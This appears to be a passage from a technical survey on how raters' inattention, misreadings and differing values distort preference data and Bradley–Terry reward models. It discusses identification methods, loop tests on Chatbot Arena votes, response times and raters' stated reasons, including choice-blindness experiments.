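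To isolate these shoppers, the method uses second derivatives. Let product 1 be the one with the best hidden feature z, and let S₁ be its choice share and x a visible feature. Then

(∂²S₁/∂z₁∂z₂) / (∂²S₁/∂z₁∂x₂) = weight on z / weight on x

In a lab experiment, people chose among e-books with visible prices and discounts that took effort to uncover. Standard estimates understated the value of the discounts, while the new method recovered the preferences people showed when they had full information. In hotel choices on Expedia, the method correctly identified location as the one feature customers couldn't see immediately in the search results.

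The same ratio works in the model of raters. Suppose s is a weight b times the difference in warmth between F and C. A worse error in F reduces F's votes, and the size of this reduction changes with C's error in proportion to a·w·w and with C's warmth in proportion to a·w·b. Dividing the first by the second cancels a and leaves a ratio of size w/b, so the developer can learn how heavily raters weigh an error relative to warmth without knowing how many of them noticed it.

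However, raters who see the error and don't care about it also drop out of the calculation. In the example, the method would give the weight that the responsive 60% put on the error, whether the other 40% were inattentive or indifferent. Abaluck and colleagues mostly assume that consumers have the same preferences, and their extension to varied preferences requires that everyone likes the hidden feature or that nobody does. This is reasonable for laptops that ship faster, but for raters it would mean assuming from the start that the whole 40% were inattentive, when the developer wanted to find out how many of them were.

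### Changing what people notice

To divide the 40%, the developer needs something that changes whether raters notice the error but not how much they mind it. For instance, one randomly chosen group could see the answers as usual while another sees them with all the dates highlighted. If highlighting makes everyone notice the wrong year, and everyone knows the right one, F's share in the second group is the informed share. Among raters who mind the error, 13% choose F anyway, compared with 80% of those who don't, so the result also shows how many had missed something they cared about:

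| F's share with dates highlighted | Raters who mind the error | Raters who mind it but had missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 27% | 80% | 20% |
| 13% | 100% | 40% |

If highlighting works on only some raters, the last column becomes a lower bound. A fall from 40% to 33%, for example, would show that at least 10% of raters had missed an error they minded.

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) varied attention in a similar way in an experiment reported in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* and later in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration*. They recruited 2,135 people online, who made 12,297 choices from menus covering every possible combination of options. People had to solve a small puzzle to understand each option. Each person saw the same menu with hard, medium and easy puzzles. Puzzle difficulty shouldn't affect which option someone wants,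 so any change in choices should come from attention.

A standard random-utility model fit the hard-puzzle choices and the easy-puzzle choices, but it needed different preferences for each, and the researchers rejected it for the pooled data. They could not reject a model in which preferences varied between people but stayed the same across all three difficulty levels, while attention changed. In that model, limited attention led an estimated 24% of people to choose something other than their favorite option with hard puzzles, 17% with medium ones and 4% with easy ones. An analyst with only the hard-puzzle data would have seen the random-utility model fit well and had no reason to doubt the preferences it implied.

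The choice of attention model still mattered. Even when Aguiar and colleagues allowed preferences to vary, Manzini and Mariotti's assumption that people notice each option independently was consistent with the data only for the hard puzzles.

Highlighting dates is less clearly neutral than making a puzzle easier. Raters may take it as a hint that the developer wants them to judge accuracy, and vote for C for that reason. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl raise a similar doubt about studies that assume advertising makes people aware of a product without making it more appealing. Moving the wrong year to the opening sentence would also make it easier to notice, but a rater could reasonably think a mistake matters more there. A safer comparison might highlight several details in both answers, such as names, places and dates, without saying why.

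Raters may also choose what to check based on what they care about, as models of rational inattention assume. The table allows for this by letting values differ between raters who missed the error and those who saw it.

### Reading the date and thinking it is right

Consideration-set models generally assume that people judge correctly whatever they notice. Manzini and Mariotti contrast their decision-maker, who can evaluate every option he considers, with a consumer who is unsure of a product's quality. But a rater may read the wrong year, "1968", carefully and believe it. Drawing her attention to the date won't help. If C gives the correct year, 1969, it may make matters worse, because she will count that as an error.

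In the numerical example, a rater who doesn't look at the dates chooses F 80% of the time. If she looks and knows the right year, this falls to 13%. If she looks and believes the landing was in 1968, it rises to G(s + w·h), or about 99%. Highlighting the dates could push raters in opposite directions. If 22% of the raters who newly looked at the dates knew the right year and the other 78% believed in 1968, the two effects would cancel and F's share would stay at 40%. The developer might then wrongly conclude that nobody had missed anything they cared about.

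An experiment that tells raters the right year would inform both those who overlooked the date and those who believed it. If F's share fell further than it did with highlighting alone, that would suggest that some raters had noticed the date and believed it.

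## When some comparisons get less attention than others

Consideration-set models treat noticing as all or nothing, but raters can also give a comparison a little attention or a lot. They can spot gibberish at a glance but may have to look up the date of the Moon landing. If raters check less when checking is harder, an almost even vote may mean either that two answers are about equally good or that few raters looked hard enough to see which was better.

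### Attention as a cost

According to the theory of rational inattention, people gather information only as far as the likely benefit justifies the effort. In the model from *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015), a person knows which options exist but not exactly what each is worth. She starts with some beliefs about their values, decides how closely to study them, and then picks the one that seems best. To represent the effort of studying, the model subtracts λ times the resulting reduction in her uncertainty from her payoff.

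Matějka and McKay prove that her best strategy makes her choices partly random, in a way that resembles the Bradley–Terry model. If v is the payoff from choosing an answer, then

log odds of choosing C = [v(C) − v(F)]/λ + [α(C) − α(F)]/λ

The weights α depend on how promising each answer seemed before she studied it, not on its actual payoff. If both answers seemed equally promising, the weights cancel and the Bradley–Terry formula remains, with each payoff divided by λ. As λ rises, her choice depends less on actual payoffs and more on first impressions. A rater who has learned that well-written answers are usually right may choose F without checking the date.

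*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) presents a test of whether people's mistakes are consistent with weighing the benefits of information against the effort of getting it. The test requires data on how often people make each choice under different facts that the analyst knows. A developer could produce such data by randomly dating the landing in F to 1968 or 1969.

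We can't infer from ordinary votes how hard a rater finds it to pay attention (λ), because doubling λ and all the payoffs together changes no choice. A rater who cares half as much about the outcome behaves exactly like one who finds checking twice as hard. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, similarly notes that standard choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive.

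### A close call and a hidden difference

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applies this theory to preference data. In Xing's model, each comparison has its own level of attention:

log odds of choosing the first answer = η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the true difference in value, meaning the difference raters would perceive after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is zero or positive. The default η covers whatever pushes raters towards an answer regardless of Δ, such as the answer's position on the screen or an eye-catching format.

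Suppose η is 0 in two comparisons. In the first, the answers differ by 0.1 and attention is 1. In the second, they differ by 1 and attention is 0.1. The log odds are 0.1 in both, so the better answer gets 52.5% of the votes each time. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A standard reward model gives both pairs a score gap of 0.1, which is only a tenth of the true difference in the second. Hidden differences may matter most for safety, for example when an answer is fluent but subtly misleading or a plan looks helpful but creates risks years later.

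Hosseini and colleagues could estimate each rater's weight from overlapping comparisons because that weight stayed the same throughout. In Xing's model, each pair of answers has its own β and η, so no estimate carries over from one pair to the next.

Xing proves that votes alone therefore can't identify the true values. Take any proposed values for the answers and any levels of attention, and let ℓ be the observed log odds for a pair. Setting η = ℓ − β·Δ for each pair reproduces every vote share exactly. The 60% vote for C, with log odds of 0.405, has all these explanations:

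| True lead of C over F | Attention | Default towards C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.405 |

In the last row, F is the better answer and C wins only because of something like its place on the screen.

If the developer can rule out defaults, they can tell from each majority which answer is better, but not by how much. Any values that rank every pair in the same order as the majority will fit the data if β is set to ℓ/Δ for each pair. Placing answers at random on the left or right removes one kind of default on average, but it doesn't remove the first impression that warm prose makes.

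Like the reliability models with one shared set of scores, Xing's model leaves out differences in values, so under it an even split must come from a small difference between the options, low attention or a default. Xing presents the equation as a simplification motivated by rational inattention, not derived from it. The equation holds exactly only for choices made under one fixed set of facts.

### Adding log odds around a loop

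Although votes can't identify attention, they can show that no single set of scores fits. Take three answers X, Y and Z. If each has a score r, then the log odds around the loop add up to zero:

[r(X) − r(Y)] + [r(Y) − r(Z)] + [r(Z) − r(X)] = 0

Xing also proves the converse. If the log odds add up to zero around every loop of compared answers, some set of scores reproduces all the vote shares. The sums are zero if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, because attention then only scales the scores up or down. If attention varies from pair to pair, the sums generally differ from zero. They can differ from zero even when the majorities are consistent, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and X beating Z.

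Passing the test doesn't show that raters paid attention to the right things. Suppose raters give each answer a fixed bonus for its warmth. The bonus becomes part of the answer's score and cancels around every loop, so the votes will still pass even though a worse answer can win repeatedly because of its tone.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

When the votes fail the test, a developer can still fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the result may be misleading. In Xing's example, the true values of X, Y and Z are 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that Y is better than Z, but find it hard to compare X with either of them:

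| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| X and Z | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Y and Z | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right every time. But the log odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no scores can reproduce these votes.

The fitted Bradley–Terry scores correctly predict each answer's total number of wins. With 100 votes on each pair, X wins 60 + 60 = 120 votes and Y wins 40 + 88 = 128. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. Y ranks first, even though X is better and 60% of raters chose X over Y.

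The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If there were twice as many votes comparing X with Y as there were for each of the other pairs, and the vote shares stayed the same, X would come first. Following the majority on each pair would avoid the mistake here, but a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared.

### How many votes a hidden difference needs

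Even when the developer knows the level of attention and there is no default, hidden differences are expensive to detect. Let δ be the size of the difference and e the acceptable probability of picking the wrong answer as better. Xing shows that the number of votes n must satisfy

n ≥ 2(1 − 2e)² / [βδ · tanh(βδ/2)]

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when that is small. For δ = 1 and e = 5%, the numerator is 1.62. With attention of 1, the denominator is about 0.462, so the developer needs at least 4 votes. With attention of 0.1, the denominator is about 0.005 and the minimum is 325. These are lower bounds that apply to any method. Simply taking the majority would require 11 votes in the first case and about 1,100 in the second.

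When βδ is small, reducing attention by a factor of ten raises the minimum number of votes about a hundredfold. If attention is zero, no number of votes is enough.

Under the standard model, a vote is most informative about a score gap when the split is close to even, so methods that choose which pairs to show raters next may favour those pairs. But if a pair splits evenly because raters can't see the difference, the developer learns almost nothing about the true values from another vote. Xing concludes that a few careful comparisons can be more useful than many careless ones, and that developers who choose questions cleverly still need to help raters see what matters.

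### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for such loops in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for one. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the comparisons, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

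For each pair of models, Xing calculated the log odds of one beating the other, then found the scores that best fit all 74 values. The cyclic share, which was 4.2%, is the part of the squared log odds that these scores can't reproduce, with more weight on pairs that had more votes.

Some of that is bound to be noise. To find out how much, Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley–Terry model was true and each pair had as many votes as in the real data. The average cyclic share was 2.5%, and 95% of the simulations were below 3.5%. The p-value for the observed share was 0.008, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

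The effect is small, however. After a correction for noise, using a single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison (a fair coin toss carries one bit). The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and also including pairs with fewer votes made the result insignificant. Xing suggests that ties add many uninformative votes that dilute the signal.

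If inattention caused the loops, they should be more common for prompts harder to judge. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding, compared with 4.5% expected from noise, and 4.1% for creative writing, compared with 2.9%. Mathematics showed no excess over noise. Xing considers this order suggestive, but even the coding result had a p-value of 0.088. The mathematics result is also hard to interpret, since finding a mistake in a proof may take a rater as much effort as finding one in a program.

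### Value differences also produce loops

The votes came from many people with many different prompts, and Xing acknowledges that pooling them can produce loops without any inattention. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y, all after studying the answers carefully. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but two thirds choose X over Y, two thirds choose Y over Z, and two thirds choose Z over X, so the majority preferences form a loop.

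Milder differences are enough to fail the loop test, even when everyone who has a preference ranks the answers in the same order. Suppose half the raters care about warmth, with a score gap of 2 between X and Y and another 2 between Y and Z, while the other half don't care and choose at random. X gets 69% of the votes against Y, and so does Y against Z. Scores that fit those two results would predict 83% for X against Z, but only 74% choose it.

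Researchers who study richer preference models often have this explanation in mind. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) states that feedback from people with differing preferences often contains circular patterns. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a single score can't represent circular majorities or preferences that vary between raters.

A single rater's preferences can also form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this happens because different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a rater might choose the warmer of two answers unless the other is much more accurate. If X is slightly more accurate than Y, and Y slightly more accurate than Z, but Z is the warmest and X the least warm, she chooses Y over X and Z over Y. She then chooses X over Z, because the difference in accuracy between them is large enough to matter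 to her. She may not have noticed the smaller differences in accuracy, or she may have noticed them and thought them too small to matter.

Loops are therefore evidence against a single shared set of scores, but they aren't evidence for inattention over differences in values. A developer could reduce the ambiguity by looking for loops in one rater's repeated votes on the same prompt, which would at least rule out the possibility that the loops came from combining different raters' votes.

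### Which answer leads when the clock runs

Response times provide evidence beyond the votes themselves. According to Xing, annotation platforms typically already record response times, and many experiments have found that people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option.

A 60% share for C doesn't prove that C has the higher average value, because the 60% may prefer C only slightly while the other 40% strongly prefer F. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out by assuming that the random part of the value difference has a symmetric distribution. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) drops that assumption and assumes only that people choose faster when the difference in value is larger.

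Imagine that all the raters start at the same moment and someone counts the votes as they arrive. If C is ahead or level at every moment, then C has at least as high an average value as F. In symbols, let T_C(t) be the fraction of C's votes that have arrived by time t, and T_F(t) the same for F. The condition is

0.6 · T_C(t) ≥ 0.4 · T_F(t) for every t

The votes that arrive by a given time come from the raters with the largest differences in value. If C leads at every point in time, then for any size of difference, at least as many raters favour C by at least that much as favour F. The average difference must then favour C or be zero.

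If F were ahead by 25 votes to 15 after ten seconds, the condition would fail, and the data would support no conclusion without further assumptions. When a symmetric model such as Bradley–Terry is correct, the condition always holds for the option with the higher value, so an analyst loses nothing by using the condition.

Applying the condition to a group also requires assuming that strength of preference affects everyone's speed in the same way. If people who like warm answers also happen to read fast, F will lead early because of their reading speed, not the strength of their preference. Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, apply response times to group preferences in surveys and use them to estimate response biases.

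In the earlier example of a chatbot for college applicants, 20% of users badly need information that slightly annoys the rest. If the 20% vote quickly, their side will lead at first, which will keep the analyst from wrongly concluding that leaving the information out is better on average. But the analyst can't use the voting times to prove that including it is better, because the side with fewer votes can't be ahead at the end of the count.

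More importantly for the Moon-landing answers, response times reflect the difference in value a rater perceives. Someone who doesn't notice the year may find F obviously better and choose it within seconds. Under the condition, her vote would count as evidence of a strong preference for F, even though she might abandon that preference as soon as she learned the date.

### Training reward models on response times

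Recent work on reward models usually relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A rater accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better answer at a rate r equal to the difference in value. She decides when the evidence reaches a barrier at a for one answer or −a for the other. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

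P(C chosen over F) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

mean decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different scale. A rater with a higher barrier is more cautious, takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

Decision times are most useful when the votes are lopsided. With a = 1, a difference of 2 gives C 98.2% of the votes and a difference of 3 gives it 99.8%. Telling these shares apart takes many votes. The mean times are 0.48 and 0.33, so decisions take about 45% longer when the difference is 2. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for large differences, the error of estimates from votes alone grows exponentially with the difference, while the error of estimates that also use times grows only polynomially. Their method outperformed training on votes alone in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including one on preferences between images.

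They built on *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which used the same psychological model for a system that chooses its own questions and assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the idea to other models of decision-making. It scores the two options +1 and −1, then divides the average choice by the average time. In the drift-diffusion model, that ratio equals r/a.

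Some raters are quick by habit, and some texts take longer to read, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by the same rater. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. This method doesn't require an exact formula for how response time depends on preference strength.

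In simulations where raters differed in speed, ResponseRank matched the standard model's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, the advantage disappeared, which confirms that it came from the times. To test the method on language models, they measured preference strength by how much raters agreed with one another rather than by real response times. A misunderstanding that many raters share would increase that agreement.

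### Close calls and hard texts

A slow vote may mean that the answers are close in value or that the difference is hard to see. The drift-diffusion model can't always separate the two. Suppose that hiding a difference slows the accumulation of evidence, so that a true difference of 1 produces a drift of only 0.1. Here are three comparisons:

| Comparison | Drift | Barrier | Votes for C | Mean decision time |
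|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close answers, patient raters | 0.1 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 |
| Large but hidden difference, patient raters | 0.1 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 |
| Large, visible difference, hasty raters | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.04 |

Response times identify the hasty raters, who decide a hundred times faster. But the first two rows have the same drift and barrier, so they produce identical votes and an identical distribution of times. Response times can therefore distinguish haste from difficulty, but they can't show whether the difficulty lies in the values or in the text.

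People may also give up quickly on a hard comparison. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that when people weigh the cost of thinking longer, they decide quickly on both very simple and very complex problems, and take longest on those in between. A later version of the paper finds this pattern when people can see how hard a problem is and adjust to it. If they stick to a fixed rule for when to stop, harder problems always take longer. A rater who sees at once that she can't check a page of legal reasoning may therefore answer as fast as one who spots an obvious mistake.

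*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) measures the complexity of a chess decision separately from the gap in quality between the available moves, and finds that both are related to how long players think. Moves that take longer tend to be worse, probably because players spend more time on harder positions. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) explains that people who decide for themselves when to stop often stop early when they are confident, which makes quick choices more accurate. Under time pressure, the pattern can reverse.

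Recorded times are also hard to interpret because they include taking in the options, while the drift-diffusion formulas cover only the decision. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this extra time as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. If a rater takes 90 seconds to read one pair and 20 to read another, the total times may not show how long she hesitated over each choice.

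A developer who allows for reading time and for each rater's usual speed could combine times with vote shares roughly like this:

| Votes | Fast decisions | Slow decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | A clear difference, or a flaw that nearly everyone missed | A hard text in which most raters found the difference |
| Nearly even | Raters who gave up, or raters with firm but opposite views | A close call, or a difference that is hard to see |

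So a slow decision suggests a hard text if the votes are one-sided. If the votes are even, it suggests a close call, provided the developer knows the relevant difference was easy to see. When raters decide quickly and split evenly, repeated votes can help separate those with firm views from those who gave up. When they decide slowly and split evenly, the developer could make the difference easier to see, as with the highlighted dates, and check whether the vote shifts.

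### Tilted bars and eye movements

Xing tested response times on an existing dataset with known correct answers. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the difference between the bars, on a scale from −3 to 3, and recorded each choice, its timing and where the person looked.

A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One step on the scale changed the log odds by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive.

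Xing concludes that response times give developers enough information to separate a near-tie from a large difference that raters failed to resolve. Response times in the experiment were longer for smaller differences, but the experiment didn't test whether they could distinguish a small difference from a large one that was hard to see, for example because the bars were blurred. Xing also points out that the task involved perception rather than preference, and that judging two paragraphs may be quite different.

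For a given difference between the bars, people were also more likely to choose the one they looked at longer. Each extra second of looking at one bar relative to the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as for one step on the scale. Looking at a bar may make people favour it, or they may look longer at a bar they have already begun to favour.

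With text, eye tracking could show whether a rater looked at the year in F. If she didn't, she can't have noticed the error and decided it was unimportant. If she did, the recording wouldn't show what she thought about the date.

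## Raters' stated reasons for their choices

A developer can ask a rater to write down what she thought about the year in F. Some datasets now include such explanations. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences, raters justified each choice. Words related to correctness, such as "accurate", appeared in 49.4% of the justifications, and words related to length appeared in 31.2%. These counts show what raters said they cared about, but a rater who believes that the Moon landing took place in 1968 may also call F "accurate".

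### Ten causes of disagreement

When raters give no reasons, researchers can read the answers and try to infer why the raters disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the higher-scored answer as the rater's preference. They called a pair "diverging" if raters favoured different answers, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging.

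The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, and a pair could have several:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
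| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. The table doesn't establish this, because its last row counts pairs in which an answer contains an error, whether or not a rater made a mistake. The researchers note that raters may miss such errors or differ about how much they matter. F and C would therefore belong in that row under either explanation of the 40% vote.

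The other rows don't rule out misunderstanding either. A rater may choose the longer answer because she likes detail, or because she skimmed it and missed a mistake near the end. The researchers saw only the answers and the votes. When three of them sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

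Standard reward models didn't distinguish pairs of answers that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed and 80% when they diverged. Training on every individual vote lowered both figures to about 67%, so the model was less confident but still didn't separate the two kinds of pair. A model that predicted a mean and a spread for each answer did somewhat better. Given one strongly diverging pair and one other pair, it would identify the diverging one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model.

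### When eight reward models disagree with a rater

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) looked for unreliable votes in Anthropic's preference data by comparing raters' votes with the choices of eight high-scoring reward models. None of the models agreed with the rater in 7% of comparisons, and only one to three did in another 19%.

To find out why, the researchers took 40 comparisons from each of four levels of agreement and gave them to three new annotators, who explained their judgments in writing. The annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". From their notes, the researchers identified six sources of unreliable feedback:

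- The original rater chose the wrong answer by mistake.
- The question was highly subjective, such as a request for travel ideas.
- People used different criteria, for example valuing a direct answer over a follow-up question.
- People used the same criteria but set different thresholds.
- Both answers contained harmful suggestions.
- Both answers were irrelevant or contained misinformation.

Only the first source is clearly a rater's mistake. It accounted for 64% of the cases in which all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original vote. It accounted for 2% of the cases in which the new annotators disagreed with each other, and the next three sources accounted for 94%.

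Some of the supposed mistakes are debatable. In one comparison, someone asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys, and all eight models disagreed. The rater may have clicked the wrong button or enjoyed the joke.

Agreement with a committee of reward models can't settle such cases, because the models learn from other people's choices. If most of those people value accuracy, all eight models may prefer C, even when a rater noticed the wrong year and still chose F. If those people often overlooked small errors in fluent prose, all eight may prefer F and match a rater's mistaken vote.

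A larger committee helps only if its members err independently. If eight models were each wrong on 20% of comparisons, all eight would be wrong on about three comparisons in a million if their errors were independent, but on up to 20% if they had learned the same bias. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match people's true preferences.

They nevertheless used the committee to clean the data. They flipped every label that all eight models rejected and removed harmlessness comparisons on which few models agreed with the rater. With GPT-4o as the judge, a language model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77% of test prompts. But GPT-4o may favor the same kinds of responses as the committee, so this result doesn't show that the flipped labels were mistakes. The researchers attributed 18% of the rejected labels they examined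 to subjective questions or differing standards, and the rule flipped those too. They also suggest the more cautious step of asking raters to recheck any label that all the models reject.

### Raters who review their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four raters recheck all their labels. The raters first read 500 short texts, each paired with a statement, and decided whether the statement followed from the text, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

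Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators upheld 82.8%. The average number of different labels per text fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had chosen and later rejected themselves. Some of the disagreement therefore came from mistakes that annotators could later recognize, but much of it remained.

In one case, the text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The annotator misread the text, since "as low as" sets no upper limit. The same annotator later rejected this reason, although two of the other three annotators accepted it.

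Reasons also made errors easier to find. About 15% of the labels were errors. When the researchers ranked labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them, 35 of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors. The count was 46 with GPT-4, which read the reasons, and 47 with a ranking based on the annotators' judgments of one another's reasons.

Like repeated votes, this method can miss misunderstandings that persist. An annotator may also reject a sound reason because someone else's looks more convincing. The task has fairly definite answers, so people can recognize a mistake when they see it again. But a rater who wrote that a child would enjoy F is unlikely to reject that reason later, whether or not she noticed the year.

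Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. When texts were ambiguous, annotators' odds of departing from the consensus label were nine times as high, but their odds of later rejecting their own label were about a third lower, as one would expect if people read an ambiguous sentence differently and stood by their readings. Some annotators also consistently accepted each other's reasons.

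Chew and colleagues see this as evidence of lasting differences in interpretation, but warn that it isn't proof. Two annotators may accept each other's reasons because they share a bad rule of thumb, such as assuming that a statement follows from a text if it uses the same words. Experts may also agree with experts and novices with novices, in which case the novices may just be wrong. With only four annotators, it is hard to tell whether either of these happened.

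### Two dates for Malaysian independence

A rater's stated reason can also show that an apparent mistake isn't one. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. Some people say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A developer whose answer key has only one date would mark the other as wrong, unless the rater's explanation showed that she meant a different event.

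Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on topics where background might matter. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. For 79% of the prompts, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two participants.

The figure is less striking than it looks because participants accepted 65% of the answers overall. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. The argument that the judgments reflect considered local views therefore depends on the written reasons, some of which drew on coherent practical or cultural considerations. Participants could also accept two answers without liking them equally, so the judgments don't show which answer they would have chosen.

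### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

The main evidence against trusting raters' stated reasons comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), in which 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked the participant to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

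Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. Wu used language models to classify the justifications, then checked the results by hand:

| Justification after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this isn't the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
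| Refers to details of the answer the person chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Refers to details of the answer the person rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chose the one that discussed the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The page then showed the other explanation, which stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and cited its claim about the brightest objects in the sky, which can't have been why they chose the first answer.

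Some participants may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured pupil dilation during such experiments and report evidence that people detect some swaps without saying so. The reasons these participants gave would be no more trustworthy, because they would have knowingly justified an answer they had rejected.

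False feedback about what someone chose can change their preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people were shown the option they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and within seconds came to like it more.

People can also give wrong reasons for their choices when nobody has swapped anything. Wu recounts a 1977 study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. Likewise, a rater who favours whichever answer is on the left may write that she chose it for its clarity, and believe it.

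### What the swaps show about votes

Wu argues that undetected swaps corrupt the training signal, but the swaps came after the participants had voted, when a developer would already have recorded their original votes. The experiment shows that people often fail to notice when someone misreports their choice, and that they may defend the answer they didn't choose. It doesn't show that the original choices were mistaken or that people would choose differently if asked again. A rater could compare two answers carefully, pick the accurate one, and forget a minute later which one it was.

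Many participants may not have cared much which answer they chose. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and people are presumably less likely to notice a swap between two answers they like about equally.

In a separate experiment on the effect of wrong labels, Wu randomly flipped 10% to 50% of the labels in Anthropic's preference data and trained reward models on the result. The smaller model's accuracy on test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for a larger one.

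A model's accuracy can stay the same even when flipped labels distort its scores. Suppose 60% of raters choose C, and someone then flips 30% of the labels at random. C's share falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. A model can still rank C above the other answer, but the gap between their scores falls from 0.405 to 0.160.

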